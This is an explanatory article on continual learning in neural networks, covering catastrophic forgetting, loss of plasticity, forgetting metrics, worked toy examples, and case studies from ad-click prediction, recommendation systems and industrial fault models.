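# When Continued Weight Updates Help a Neural Network and When They Cause Forgetting

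## What a weight update changes, and how forgetting is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them until the outputs agree with a set of examples. Engineers train most networks before release, then freeze the weights and use the networks on data that may differ from the examples, a difference known as distribution shift. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning in which networks keep training as new data arrive.

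Further training can repair the errors that a shift in the data causes, but it can also do damage in two ways. The better-known is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier material after training on later material, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in small networks in 1989. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network can become slower to learn anything new after long training, whether or not it still handles the old material well.

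### Weights, loss and the gradient step

Take a network small enough to follow by hand. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, so that an input x = (x₁, x₂) and weights w = (w₁, w₂) give the prediction w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A loss measures how far the prediction lies from the target y; half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², is a common choice. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss climbs as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

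new w = w − η × gradient = w + η(y − w·x)x

Here η is the step size. The correction is the error times the input, so weights with larger inputs change more, and those with zero input don't change. If η equals 1 divided by the squared length of x, a single step removes all the error on that example.

Under this formula, a step taken for the input x also changes the prediction for any other input x′, by η(y − w·x)(x·x′). The factor x·x′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. When overlapping inputs need similar corrections, a step on one improves the prediction for the other, which is why training on some photographs of cats helps with new ones. If they need opposite corrections, training on a new input makes the predictions for old inputs worse.

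Deep networks, which stack many such layers, follow the same rule for small steps, except that the relevant overlap is between gradients. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) turned this into a test. The method stores some examples from each old task, computes the gradient of the loss on them, and takes its dot product with the gradient for the new example. If the dot product is negative, the planned step will probably raise the old loss, so the method replaces it with the nearest step that does not conflict with the old tasks' gradients.

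### What can change in the data

Suppose a network reads chest X-rays. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images, the inputs shift, but the same lungs still call for the same diagnosis. If more patients have pneumonia in winter, the frequency of the answers shifts. Pneumonia looks the same as before, but the best guess for an ambiguous image may change because the disease is now more common. If a medical body changes the criteria for a disease, the correct answer itself shifts, and an image that used to deserve one label may now deserve another.

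When the inputs shift, one set of weights may well work for both old and new data. When the frequency of answers shifts, correcting the odds that the network assigns to each label may be enough. When the correct answer changes, no single function of the picture can fit both the old and new labels unless something in the input shows which rule applies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato give their network a task descriptor along with each input, since the same input may appear in two tasks with different targets.

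Whether an update that erases old behaviour counts as damage depends on whether the network will encounter the old data again. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) count a change as a failure only if it harms abilities that still apply or that may be needed later. By that standard, a diagnostic network that forgets a withdrawn definition has improved, even though its score on the old test set falls. But a network that forgets every summer what it learned from winter data has a problem, because winter data will return.

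Recurrence is common in practice. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that trains on data from one country at a time and must work in all of them. They also mention online shops and search engines, whose data change on weekends, paydays and holidays and then change back.

A network can also score poorly on old data without having lost what it learned. Meinert and colleagues describe agents that receive the same observation under two objectives requiring incompatible actions. Such an agent may retain both behaviours but pick the wrong one, because the observation doesn't indicate which objective applies.

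### Where the error comes from

A gradient step needs an error, and a deployed network often has no correct answer to compare its output with. The most informative signal is the true outcome, such as whether a customer clicked or a machine broke down. Ordinary text also supplies true outcomes, because the next word is always available to check a prediction against. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, gives the standard loss as the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A word given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a word given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

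Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same formula to demonstrations. Someone writes a good response to a prompt, and SFT raises the probability of that response. But a demonstration is usually only one of many acceptable answers, so the loss also penalises good answers with different wording.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempt and receives a reward, a number that scores the attempt but doesn't indicate what a better one would have been. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Chen and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation, a widely used RL method that limits how much an update can raise the training objective by moving an attempt's probability far from its previous value. This keeps any single batch of scores from changing the model too much.

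User approval is a reward that comes from people, who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers. Developers can train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as rewards, or they can directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. People may approve of false answers.

The weakest signal is the model's own confidence. A training rule can use it without labels, by making the network's predictions more confident on the inputs it receives. This can help the network adapt to a new kind of input if its predictions are mostly right, but it reinforces any wrong predictions, and the signal contains no information that would reveal the error.

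### Two tasks and two weights

The two-weight network is enough to show forgetting. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The weights start at w = (1, 0), so the prediction is already correct. Task B also has one example, the input (cos t, sin t) with target 0. This input has length 1 and is at an angle t to A's input.

Before any update, the network predicts cos t for B, so its error is −cos t. One full step adds −cos t × (cos t, sin t) to the weights and brings them to (1 − cos²t, −cos t sin t). The prediction for B is now exactly right, but the prediction for A, which is the first weight, has dropped from 1 to 1 − cos²t.

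| Angle between inputs | Weights after fitting B | Prediction on A (target 1) | Weights that solve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 60° | (0.75, −0.43) | 0.75 | (1, −0.58) |
| 45° | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| 10° | (0.03, −0.17) | 0.03 | (1, −5.67) |
| 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | none |

At 90 degrees the inputs do not overlap and A loses nothing. At 45 degrees A loses half its value, although the network had enough capacity for both tasks, since w = (1, −1) would have solved them. It forgot because the update for B moved the weights to the nearest values that fit B, and B's error contained no information about A. At 0 degrees the two tasks attach different targets to the same input, so no weights satisfy both, and we can only decide which target still matters.

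The error at 45 degrees comes from the order of training, so training on A again helps. Fitting A again and then B leaves the prediction on A at 0.75, and another round gives 0.875. Each round multiplies the remaining error by cos²t, which is one half at this angle. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.97, so the error takes about 75 rounds to fall below 0.1. Replay works for the same reason, but it mixes old examples into new training instead of waiting for the old task to return.

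The conflict test of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also works here. Once a first small step for B has disturbed A, the two gradients conflict, and the method removes the part of the step that lies along A's input. From then on, only the second weight changes, and the network ends up very near (1, −1). At 0 degrees, this removes the whole step, so the network learns almost nothing of B.

Evron and colleagues analyzed the general case of linear models with more weights than each task needs. Training to zero loss on a task projects the weights onto the nearest point that fits it, so training on a sequence of tasks amounts to a sequence of projections. For two tasks, they found that forgetting after one pass is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and worst in between. This differs from the table above because they consider only tasks that some shared set of weights of limited size can solve. Under that condition,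 identical inputs must have identical targets, and nearly identical inputs must have nearly identical targets, so training on very similar inputs causes little forgetting. In the two-weight example, the targets stay at 1 and 0 however close the inputs come, so the correct answer changes between tasks even when the inputs barely do.

A network can still forget earlier tasks when a single set of weights would solve all of them. Evron and colleagues construct long sequences of such tasks in which a model trained on each task once loses nearly everything it learned earlier. When the same tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero as training continues. These theorems are about linear models and apply to deep networks only under special conditions, but they separate the effect of task order from the effect of capacity more cleanly than an experiment can.

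### The accuracy table

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a network on every task after each stage of training. They record the results in a table, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The invented figures below are for three tasks with two possible answers each, so guessing scores 0.50.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
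| After task 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After task 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The final accuracy is 0.75, the average of the last row. Backward transfer, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it, compares the last row with each earlier task's score just after its own training. Task 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and task 2 from 0.85 to 0.75, so backward transfer is the average change, −0.15. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on earlier tasks. Forward transfer compares the network's score on a task just before training on it with an untrained network's score. The network scored 0.10 above this baseline on task 2 and 0.15 above it on task 3, so forward transfer is the average, 0.125.

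*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines average forgetting as the drop from each task's best past score to its current score, averaged across the earlier tasks. Task 1 peaked at 0.90, after training on task 2 had helped it, and has since lost 0.30. Task 2 has lost 0.10, so the average is 0.20. Backward transfer doesn't capture the rise and fall of task 1 because it compares only the score just after training on that task with the final score.

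Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When the network trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, its final accuracy was 0.43 and its backward transfer was −0.40. The same network reached 0.89 when the same data was shuffled together, so limited capacity did not cause the low accuracy. With a single pass per task, backward transfer was only −0.08, but the network had also learned each task less well. Its average accuracy on a task just after training on it, worked out from the published averages, was about 0.61, against about 0.81 with five passes, so it had less to forget.

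Papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas, so their scores are comparable only where the formulas match. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test built on photographs that change over time, defines backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal, without subtracting earlier scores. For the table above, this gives 0.75, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −0.15. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware detection, subtracts the earlier score but averages over every later stage, which gives −0.07. Its formula for forward transfer leaves out the guessing baseline and gives 0.58 instead of 0.125.

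Accuracy can also mislead. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that average forgetting counts confusion between similar classes as lost knowledge. A network trained only on cats and cars will recognise cats easily, but its score on cats may fall once it has to tell them from lynxes, even if it has forgotten nothing about cats. Meinert and colleagues draw attention to the stability gap, a steep drop in accuracy on old tasks at the start of new training. The drop partly reverses later, so tests at the end of each task miss it.

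Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, examined where in the network forgetting occurs. They trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks and measured forgetting first through the model's output layer, as is usual, and then by freezing everything beneath that layer and training a new classifier on top. Forgetting was often severe by the usual measure, but the new classifier recovered most of the old tasks, with backward transfer near zero for most models and methods.

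When models had been trained on tasks one after another without protection against forgetting, retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together. It closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap for models that had used replay or similar protection. Much of what looks like erased knowledge is thus a mismatch between the output layer and the layers below it. The mismatch still gives users wrong answers, and fixing it requires labelled data from the old tasks, but retraining the output layer is far less work than learning those tasks again.

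### Stability and plasticity

Forgetting appears in the accuracy table as scores that fall down a column. Loss of plasticity appears along the diagonal, when later tasks reach lower scores than earlier ones despite being no harder and getting the same amount of training. A network can have either problem without the other. It may learn each new task perfectly but retain none of them, or it may stop changing and so forget nothing but be unable to learn. Meinert and colleagues therefore ask for repeated tests of new learning as training continues, alongside the tests of old abilities.

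Chaudhry and colleagues measure a related failing, intransigence, which is how far the network's accuracy on a new task falls below that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. If the reference model scored 0.95 on task 3 in the table, intransigence there would be 0.05. Intransigence can be high even without gradual damage from earlier training. A training rule that penalises changes to the weights that old tasks depend on will reduce forgetting but cause intransigence from the start, and relaxing the penalty reverses both effects.

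This tension between keeping and changing is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. The name comes from Stephen Grossberg, a mathematical modeller of the brain, who wanted to know how people can learn quickly throughout their lives without losing what they learned before. *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) has a section titled "The Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adult Perception". His answer was adaptive resonance theory, which he introduced in 1976. In outline, the model compares each input with its stored categories, refines a category if the match is close enough, and otherwise opens a new one. *Admiring the Great Mountain* (2019), a tribute for his eightieth birthday, credits the theory with solving the dilemma. That judgment comes from admirers, however, and the model needs more storage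 as experience adds new categories.

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) finds the same dilemma in many, if not all, memory systems of finite capacity, because new memories must be stored in the connections that already hold old ones. It is less clear how much this constrains a large network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) argues that the dilemma need not apply to a network as a whole, since many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Weights can therefore change a lot without any forgetting, so a measured change in them is poor evidence of forgetting.

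The argument shows that harmless updates can exist, but an ordinary gradient step may not find them. In the 45-degree case, some weights solved both tasks, but the step for B did not lead to them. Kim and colleagues did find a trade-off inside their language models. When they measured how cleanly the layers below the output separated the classes, models that gained more on new tasks tended to lose more on old ones. The correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measure. Those combinations reuse ten models, so they are not 150 independent confirmations. At the output layer, the correlation was weak, and its sign varied between models.

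Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a strong trade-off as a sign that either the network is full or the training method uses its capacity badly. But the trade-off can remain even when there is spare capacity. Meinert and colleagues cite work by Anand and Precup on agents that use no neural network, only a table that stores a separate value estimate for each action in each situation. When conditions change, such an agent must either overwrite its old estimates to act well now or keep them and act worse. Making the table bigger does not help it choose which estimates to keep.

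## Ad-click and maintenance models that learn from each new outcome

Websites that sell advertising need to estimate how likely a user is to click on each ad, and they soon see whether the user clicks. This makes click prediction well suited to continued training. New ads and new users shift the inputs, and changing tastes shift the correct answers, but new outcomes keep correcting the model's errors. Forgetting does little harm, since most old ads never come back. Models that predict faults in machines also learn from true outcomes, but factories return to old products and settings, so what a model learned earlier may become useful again months later.

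### Google's click predictor

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that Google then used for ads in its search results. For each search, Google ran an auction among the ads that matched the query, and estimated click probabilities helped decide which ads appeared, in what order and at what price. The model that estimated these probabilities had a single layer with billions of weights. It added up the weights of the features present, such as words in the query and the ad, and converted the total into a probability p.

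The user's response supplies the label y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The gradient for each weight is (p − y) times its input, where p is the predicted probability of a click. If the model predicts 0.02, a click raises the weights involved by an amount proportional to 0.98, and a non-click lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.02. Forty-nine non-clicks therefore cancel one click, and the prediction settles at 0.02 when the real click rate is 1 in 50. If users tire of the ad and click less often, the decreases outweigh the increases and the prediction falls.

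Since clicks are rare, Google trained on every search that led to a click but on only a fraction of the others. It gave the sampled searches without clicks more weight so that the model wouldn't overestimate click rates. For example, if Google kept one in ten of these searches, each counted ten times.

A typical training example had hundreds of non-zero features out of billions, so each update changed only hundreds of weights. An ad for running shoes and an ad for mortgages share few features, so training on one barely affects predictions for the other. The team tried to save memory by making features share weights, but this made predictions less accurate when the model had fewer than several billion weights.

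Google also gave each weight its own step size. To explain why, McMahan and colleagues imagine a model that estimates how often each of ten coins lands heads. If the step size for a coin is 1 divided by the square root of its number of flips, a coin with 10,000 flips gets a step of 0.01 and a coin with 100 flips gets 0.1. A single schedule for all the coins would also shrink the step for the rarely flipped coin, even though the model still has little data on it.

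In Google's test, separate step sizes reduced AucLoss by 11.2 per cent, and the team considered even a 1 per cent reduction large. AucLoss is 1 minus AUC, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked example gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Both models kept learning, so the result doesn't measure how much better an updated model is than a frozen one.

### ByteDance's Monolith

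Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) report a test of that kind in *Monolith*, their paper on a recommendation system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Monolith combines a deep network with embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that represent users, videos and so on. Earlier systems often saved memory by letting several users or items share an embedding, so learning about one changed the predictions for the others. Monolith gives each user and item its own embedding. When Liu and colleagues made about 8 per cent of users and 3 per cent of films share embeddings in a model of film ratings, its AUC fell. Monolith also deletes embeddings that have gone unused for a set time, a deliberate kind of forgetting that frees memory with little downside.

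After initial training on stored data, Monolith keeps training on the live stream of user actions. About once a minute, the training machines send the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed embeddings would take up about 400 megabytes, compared with several terabytes for the whole model. The weights of the deep network change more slowly, so ByteDance copied them once a day, when traffic was low.

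Liu and colleagues measured the benefit on seven days of public ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then went through the last two in order, testing the model on each slice of data before training on it. Updating the model about every five hours gave an AUC of 79.66 per cent, against 79.42 for a model that stopped learning after day five. Hourly updates raised the AUC to 79.78 and half-hourly updates to 79.80, while the frozen model stayed near 79.4.

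Updating every half hour cut AucLoss by 1.8 per cent, which would have counted as a large gain at Google, although the two companies' data may not be comparable. Updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of that gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. The frozen model was also trained on up to two days' less data, so some of the gain may come from having more examples rather than fresher ones.

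ByteDance then compared continuous and batch training on live ads for a week and reported daily AUC improvements of 14 to 18 per cent. On the Criteo data, the relative improvement was less than half a per cent. The paper does not explain how ByteDance calculated the live figures or how often it retrained the batch model, so those figures are better evidence that updating helped than of how much it helped.

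### How large a step to take

A model with one weight shows why moderate updating can beat both freezing and rapid updating. Its weight w estimates a quantity that drifts, such as the appeal of an ad. At each step, the model receives an observation y, which is the true value plus random noise with variance r. It then moves w a fraction s of the way towards y, to w + s(y − w). The true value then changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance q.

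If the weight was off by e before the update, the update shrinks that error to (1 − s)e but adds s times the noise. The drift then adds a further error. These three parts are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error V becomes

new V = (1 − s)²V + s²r + q

After many steps V stops changing. Setting the new V equal to the old one and solving gives

V = (s²r + q) / (s(2 − s))

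The table gives the result for r = 1, with a slow drift and with none.

| Step size s | Squared error, drifting target (q = 0.01) | Squared error, fixed target (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1 |

At a step size of s = 0.01, the model averages out nearly all the noise but lags far behind the drifting target. At s = 0.5, it keeps up with the target but also follows the noise. The best step size satisfies s²r = q(1 − s), where q is the drift variance and r is the noise variance, which gives about 0.095 here. When drift is slow compared with noise, the best step size is close to √(q/r), so if the drift variance is 100 times smaller, the best step is about ten times smaller.

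A frozen model that starts out exact has an expected squared error of 0.01 after one step, 0.02 after two, and so on. After 11 steps, its error exceeds the long-run error of a model that updates with s = 0.1. If the updating model also starts out exact, it has the lower error from the ninth step on. With s = 0.01, however, the updating model's error settles at 0.51, which the frozen model takes 51 steps to reach.

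If the target is fixed, the frozen model stays exact, and updating with s = 0.1 only adds noise, which raises the error from zero to 0.053. A model that starts out wrong should update at first, but with shrinking steps. If the nth step is 1/n, the weight is the plain average of all observations so far, and its squared error is r/n, which falls towards zero. But such a model hardly responds if the target starts to move later. Google's step sizes also shrink as evidence accumulates, which suits stable click rates better than drifting ones, but a new ad with new features still gets large steps.

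### Labels that arrive late or never

When a label arrives k steps late, it describes the target as it was k steps earlier, and the drift since then adds kq to the squared error whatever the step size. In the example above, a delay of ten steps raises the error at s = 0.1 from 0.105 to 0.205.

A shopper may buy something days after seeing it. Monolith stores the features of each request, on disk if the wait is long, and pairs them with the user's action when it arrives. But engineers must still decide how long to wait before recording that a user didn't buy. If 2 per cent of users eventually buy, but 30 per cent of those buyers do so after the cut-off and are counted as non-buyers, the model will learn a purchase rate of 1.4 per cent. A longer wait makes the labels more accurate, but the model then trains on older data.

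Delay can also bias the first labels a model receives. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) proposes updating a model of repair times with the results of real repairs. Quick repairs finish first, so the first labels overrepresent them. Suppose a garage starts repairing a new type of car, and half of these repairs take two days while the other half take twenty. Every such repair it completes in the first ten days will be a two-day job, so a model that learns only from completed repairs will badly underestimate the average repair time.

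Other labels never arrive, because Google's model could learn only from ads that it had helped to select. If it overrated an ad, the ad kept appearing and the lack of clicks corrected the estimate, but an underrated ad lost auctions and so produced no data to correct the mistake. The model could easily underrate an ad by chance, since an ad that users click 3 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of getting no clicks in its first 30 appearances.

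McMahan and colleagues therefore wrote that the system must sometimes show ads about which it has little data, in place of ads already known to be good. They calculated an uncertainty score from the same counts that set the step sizes, so ads with rarely seen features got higher scores. They separately corrected predictions that were too high or too low on average, but noted that because of the feedback loop, they could not give theoretical guarantees for this correction without strong additional assumptions.

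Maintenance models have a similar problem. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and a technician replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed. No failure follows even when the warning was correct, so a careless update could treat the warning as a false alarm.

### Machines that return to earlier work

Suppose a machine makes product A, switches to B and later returns to A, and the two products require different predictions. With s = 0.1, a single weight loses 90 per cent of its setting for A within 22 steps on B, and takes as many steps to recover when A returns. Separate weights for each product would prevent this, as Monolith's separate embeddings do for users. But a deep network also shares weights between products. Sharing can help it learn a new product from fewer examples, but makes interference possible again.

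*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) studies forgetting with data from the German engineering company Bosch, including measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process. According to the paper, manufacturers often can't keep old data for retraining because of its volume, governance rules or the limits of their systems. The paper's method, ReCL, reconstructs old training examples from the trained network's weights and combines them with the new data.

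Training data can be reconstructed from a classifier's weights because training pushes the classifier towards weights that separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible, and the examples nearest the boundary determine those weights. As a rough illustration, if a network's only two weights start at zero and it learns a single example, the weights end up as a multiple of that example's input. Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on the Bosch data and on four public datasets. A company that deleted its old data to satisfy governance rules would need to check whether those rules also cover the reconstructions.

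When the old data are still available, retraining on everything may work better. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) trained a model of battery wear on three manufacturing batches in turn, with a penalty on changes to weights that had mattered for earlier batches. Its average error on test batteries was 0.021, compared with 0.006 for the same model trained on all the batches together. The paper's explanation is that the batches were too similar for forgetting to be a problem, so the penalty couldn't help. But the paper also found that the model lost some of what it had learned from earlier batches, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

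*ProDER* (2025), which predicts faults in electricity grids, uses a model trained only on the newest data as its lower bound. Its upper bounds are models trained on all the data at once or retrained at each stage on everything so far. A method that beats the lower bound may still be a poor choice if the company can afford to keep its data and retrain.

*Continual Learning for very Short-Term Load Forecasting*, from HKHLR, a high-performance-computing centre in Hesse, Germany, describes 260 experiments in forecasting the electrical load of industrial machines. Methods that learned continually while protecting old knowledge predicted better over time than both a frozen model and one retrained only on new data. This is good evidence that these methods can handle changes in the data, but the researchers introduced those changes by hand, and a real factory may produce fewer or different ones.

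Low forgetting is also possible in machine fault diagnosis. In *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025) trained a model on a series of operating conditions while replaying examples from earlier ones. They reported accuracy of up to 88.96 per cent and average forgetting as low as 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. In *Replay driven continual learning*, Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) also replayed selected old data as industrial sensor readings changed. In click prediction, replayed examples would often describe ads that no longer exist.

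*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) covers virtual metrology, which predicts the physical measurements of a silicon wafer from sensor readings. The model updates after each wafer as the equipment wears and technicians service it. According to the paper, existing methods update the whole model uniformly, even though some of its knowledge of the process is stable. The paper's method tries to separate that stable knowledge from what changes.

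### Deciding when to update

Many companies retrain their models on a schedule. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a production system that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware. Each night it trains a new model on about 750,000 job attempts from the previous 30 days, holding out the latest day to test the model's accuracy. The results of the jobs LEAP places become training data for the next night.

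The length of such a window has the same effect as the step size. In the drifting example, averaging the last n observations gives a squared error of r/n + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n). With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the best window is 17 observations, with an error of 0.12. A window of 100 has an error of 0.35 because most of its data are out of date.

Insurers may prefer to retrain from scratch on all their data at intervals. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) gives one reason, which is that frequent model changes are hard to implement in a heavily regulated industry. It also argues that continuous updates often use only part of the data and may generalise less well. Retraining on all the data makes sense when risks are stable, but if they drift, the oldest data will bias the model's prices towards risks that have since changed.

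The best interval between retrainings balances the resources each one uses against the error that builds up in between. Suppose a team treats one retraining as equivalent to C units of squared error. Retraining every k steps then adds C/k per step, and the drift between retrainings adds an average of about qk/2. The total is lowest at k = √(2C/q), which is 20 steps if C = 2 and q = 0.01. If q fell to 0.0001, the best interval would be 200 steps, and a team that still retrained every 20 steps would be retraining ten times too often.

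Drift detection triggers retraining when the data or the model's errors appear to change, rather than on a fixed schedule. Some detectors compare new inputs with the training data, which requires no labels. They miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same, and they may trigger retraining for new inputs that the model already handles well. Other detectors track the model's errors, so they have to wait for labels and may need many of them.

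If a frozen model's squared error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in the drifting example, the average squared gap between its predictions and the observations rises only from 1.1 to 1.2, because noise adds 1 to both figures. The drift causes this rise in ten steps, but if the noise is normally distributed, the rise takes about 970 labels to reach two standard errors. A sudden jump of 3 in the true value would raise the average to about 10, which a few labels would reveal. Error alarms are therefore better suited to abrupt changes, such as a badly fitted part, than to slow drift, which small regular updates can track.

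*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes that teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when drift passes a fixed threshold. A setting that works in one period can trigger too many or too few updates in another. The paper instead proposes repeatedly choosing whether to wait or fine-tune, based on the current signs of drift, the resources an update requires and the delay in feedback.

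To compare a new model with a frozen copy of the old one, a company should have both predict the same new examples before the new model trains on them. Google compared its models this way, scoring each prediction before training on the example, so it could use all the data for both testing and training. McMahan and colleagues insisted on identical data because click rates vary by country and time of day, which makes raw scores from different periods misleading.

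They also broke the results down by country and topic, because a small overall gain can hide losses in particular groups. Logged data contain outcomes only for ads that Google had shown, so they considered tests on live traffic important despite the greater expense. A factory would need a breakdown by product, as well as saved examples from products it isn't currently making, because new data alone can't show whether the update has made predictions for those products worse.

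## A network taught one set of facts after another

An ad model loses little by forgetting, since most old ads never return. A network learning arithmetic still needs its old facts, because 1 + 3 equals 4 even after training moves on to 2 + 3. In their 1989 report on catastrophic forgetting, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen tested whether a network could learn sums like these in stages. The second stage introduced new sums, but the answers to the first set stayed the same, and a single set of weights could fit both. The network still lost the first set within a few passes through the second.

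### The addition experiment

The network had 28 inputs, a middle layer of 50 units and 24 outputs, joined by 2,600 weights. Each digit switched on three neighbouring inputs in a row of 12, and the pattern moved one place along for the next digit, so consecutive digits shared two inputs. Four more inputs marked the operation. If one of these stood for the plus sign, 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 shared six of their seven active inputs, and the angle between their input patterns was about 31 degrees. The outputs used the same code for the two digits of the answer.

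McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 sums containing a 1. After about 35 passes, every output was within 0.1 of its target. They then trained it on 17 sums containing a 2, and kept testing it on the first set without training on that set again. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right number's pattern than to any other number's.

In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt the experiment, report that the network got 57 per cent of the ones right after one pass through the twos and 30 per cent after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the later figures as 20 per cent within five passes, 1 per cent after ten, and none by the fifteenth. Even the answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got much worse at first. The network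 learned addition without trouble when the sums came in random order, so it had enough capacity.

People forget the first set of facts more slowly than a network does. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra inputs to mark which list applied. After an amount of training on the second list that left people recalling about half of the first, the network could recall almost none of it.

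McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of middle units and the step size, training longer on the first list, freezing some of the weights, and using targets of 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. The two-weight network shows why some of them have so little effect. With a smaller step, the weights take longer to reach (0.5, −0.5) after the switch to task B at 45 degrees, but they still reach it. Longer training on A changes nothing, because A's error is already zero.

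Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in 1990 in networks that had to recognise items from earlier training. A single exposure to new material could destroy well-learned memories, and adding middle units didn't help. The networks also became worse at telling old items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people become better at it. French describes one way this can happen. If a network classifies an item as familiar when it can reproduce that item at its output, then after enough training it may learn to copy any input, and so classify new items as familiar too.

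### Replay

Hetherington and Seidenberg confirmed the original result with 16 sums in each set. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct answers on the first set fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes. But they objected that no school teaches arithmetic in such strict blocks. Children's exercises usually mix new sums with some from earlier lessons.

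They therefore trained the network in five overlapping stages, adding the twos while it still practised the ones, then adding the threes, and so on. Adding the twos slightly lowered performance on the ones, but it quickly recovered. Later additions caused smaller drops. After 35 training passes without the ones, during which it practised other sums 2,730 times, the network still got 91 per cent of the ones right.

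This is replay. If a share r of the training examples comes from the old task A and the rest from the new task B, the network minimises

r × L_A + (1 − r) × L_B

where L_A and L_B are the losses on the two tasks. In the two-weight example at 45 degrees, both losses are zero at (1, −1), so training ends there for any share between 0 and 1. The share does affect what happens on the way. With small steps and r = 0.5, the prediction on A dips from 1 to 0.80 before it recovers. With r = 0.1, it dips to 0.60 and takes about three times as long to recover. This is the stability gap in miniature.

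Replay cannot reconcile answers that contradict each other. If the old set A gives an input the target 1 and the new set B gives the same input the target 0, the prediction settles at r, the fraction of training examples replayed from A. A network that replays one old example in ten will therefore output 0.1. If the old answer is obsolete, replay keeps the network from fully learning the new one.

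Chen and colleagues consider replay the most direct defence against forgetting, but note that it requires storage and that keeping old data raises privacy problems. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a method that doesn't require keeping the old data. Before new training begins, it feeds random inputs to the old network and records the outputs. These input-output pairs, which Robins called pseudopatterns, then replace the old examples during training. French reports that they greatly reduce forgetting, though not as much as real examples do.

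The two-weight network shows how pseudopatterns can interfere with new learning. After task A, its weights are (1, 0), so the random input (0, 1) produces an output of 0. Replaying that pair holds the second weight at 0, although A never required this and B needs the weight to reach −1. Random inputs preserve all of the old network's behaviour, including its behaviour on inputs irrelevant to the old task. Modern versions use a generator trained on the old data, so that the replayed inputs resemble that data.

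In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain also relies on replay. In their account, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records a new experience quickly. It then reactivates the memory many times while other experiences arrive. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. This lets the neocortex learn what many experiences have in common without any single one overwriting the rest.

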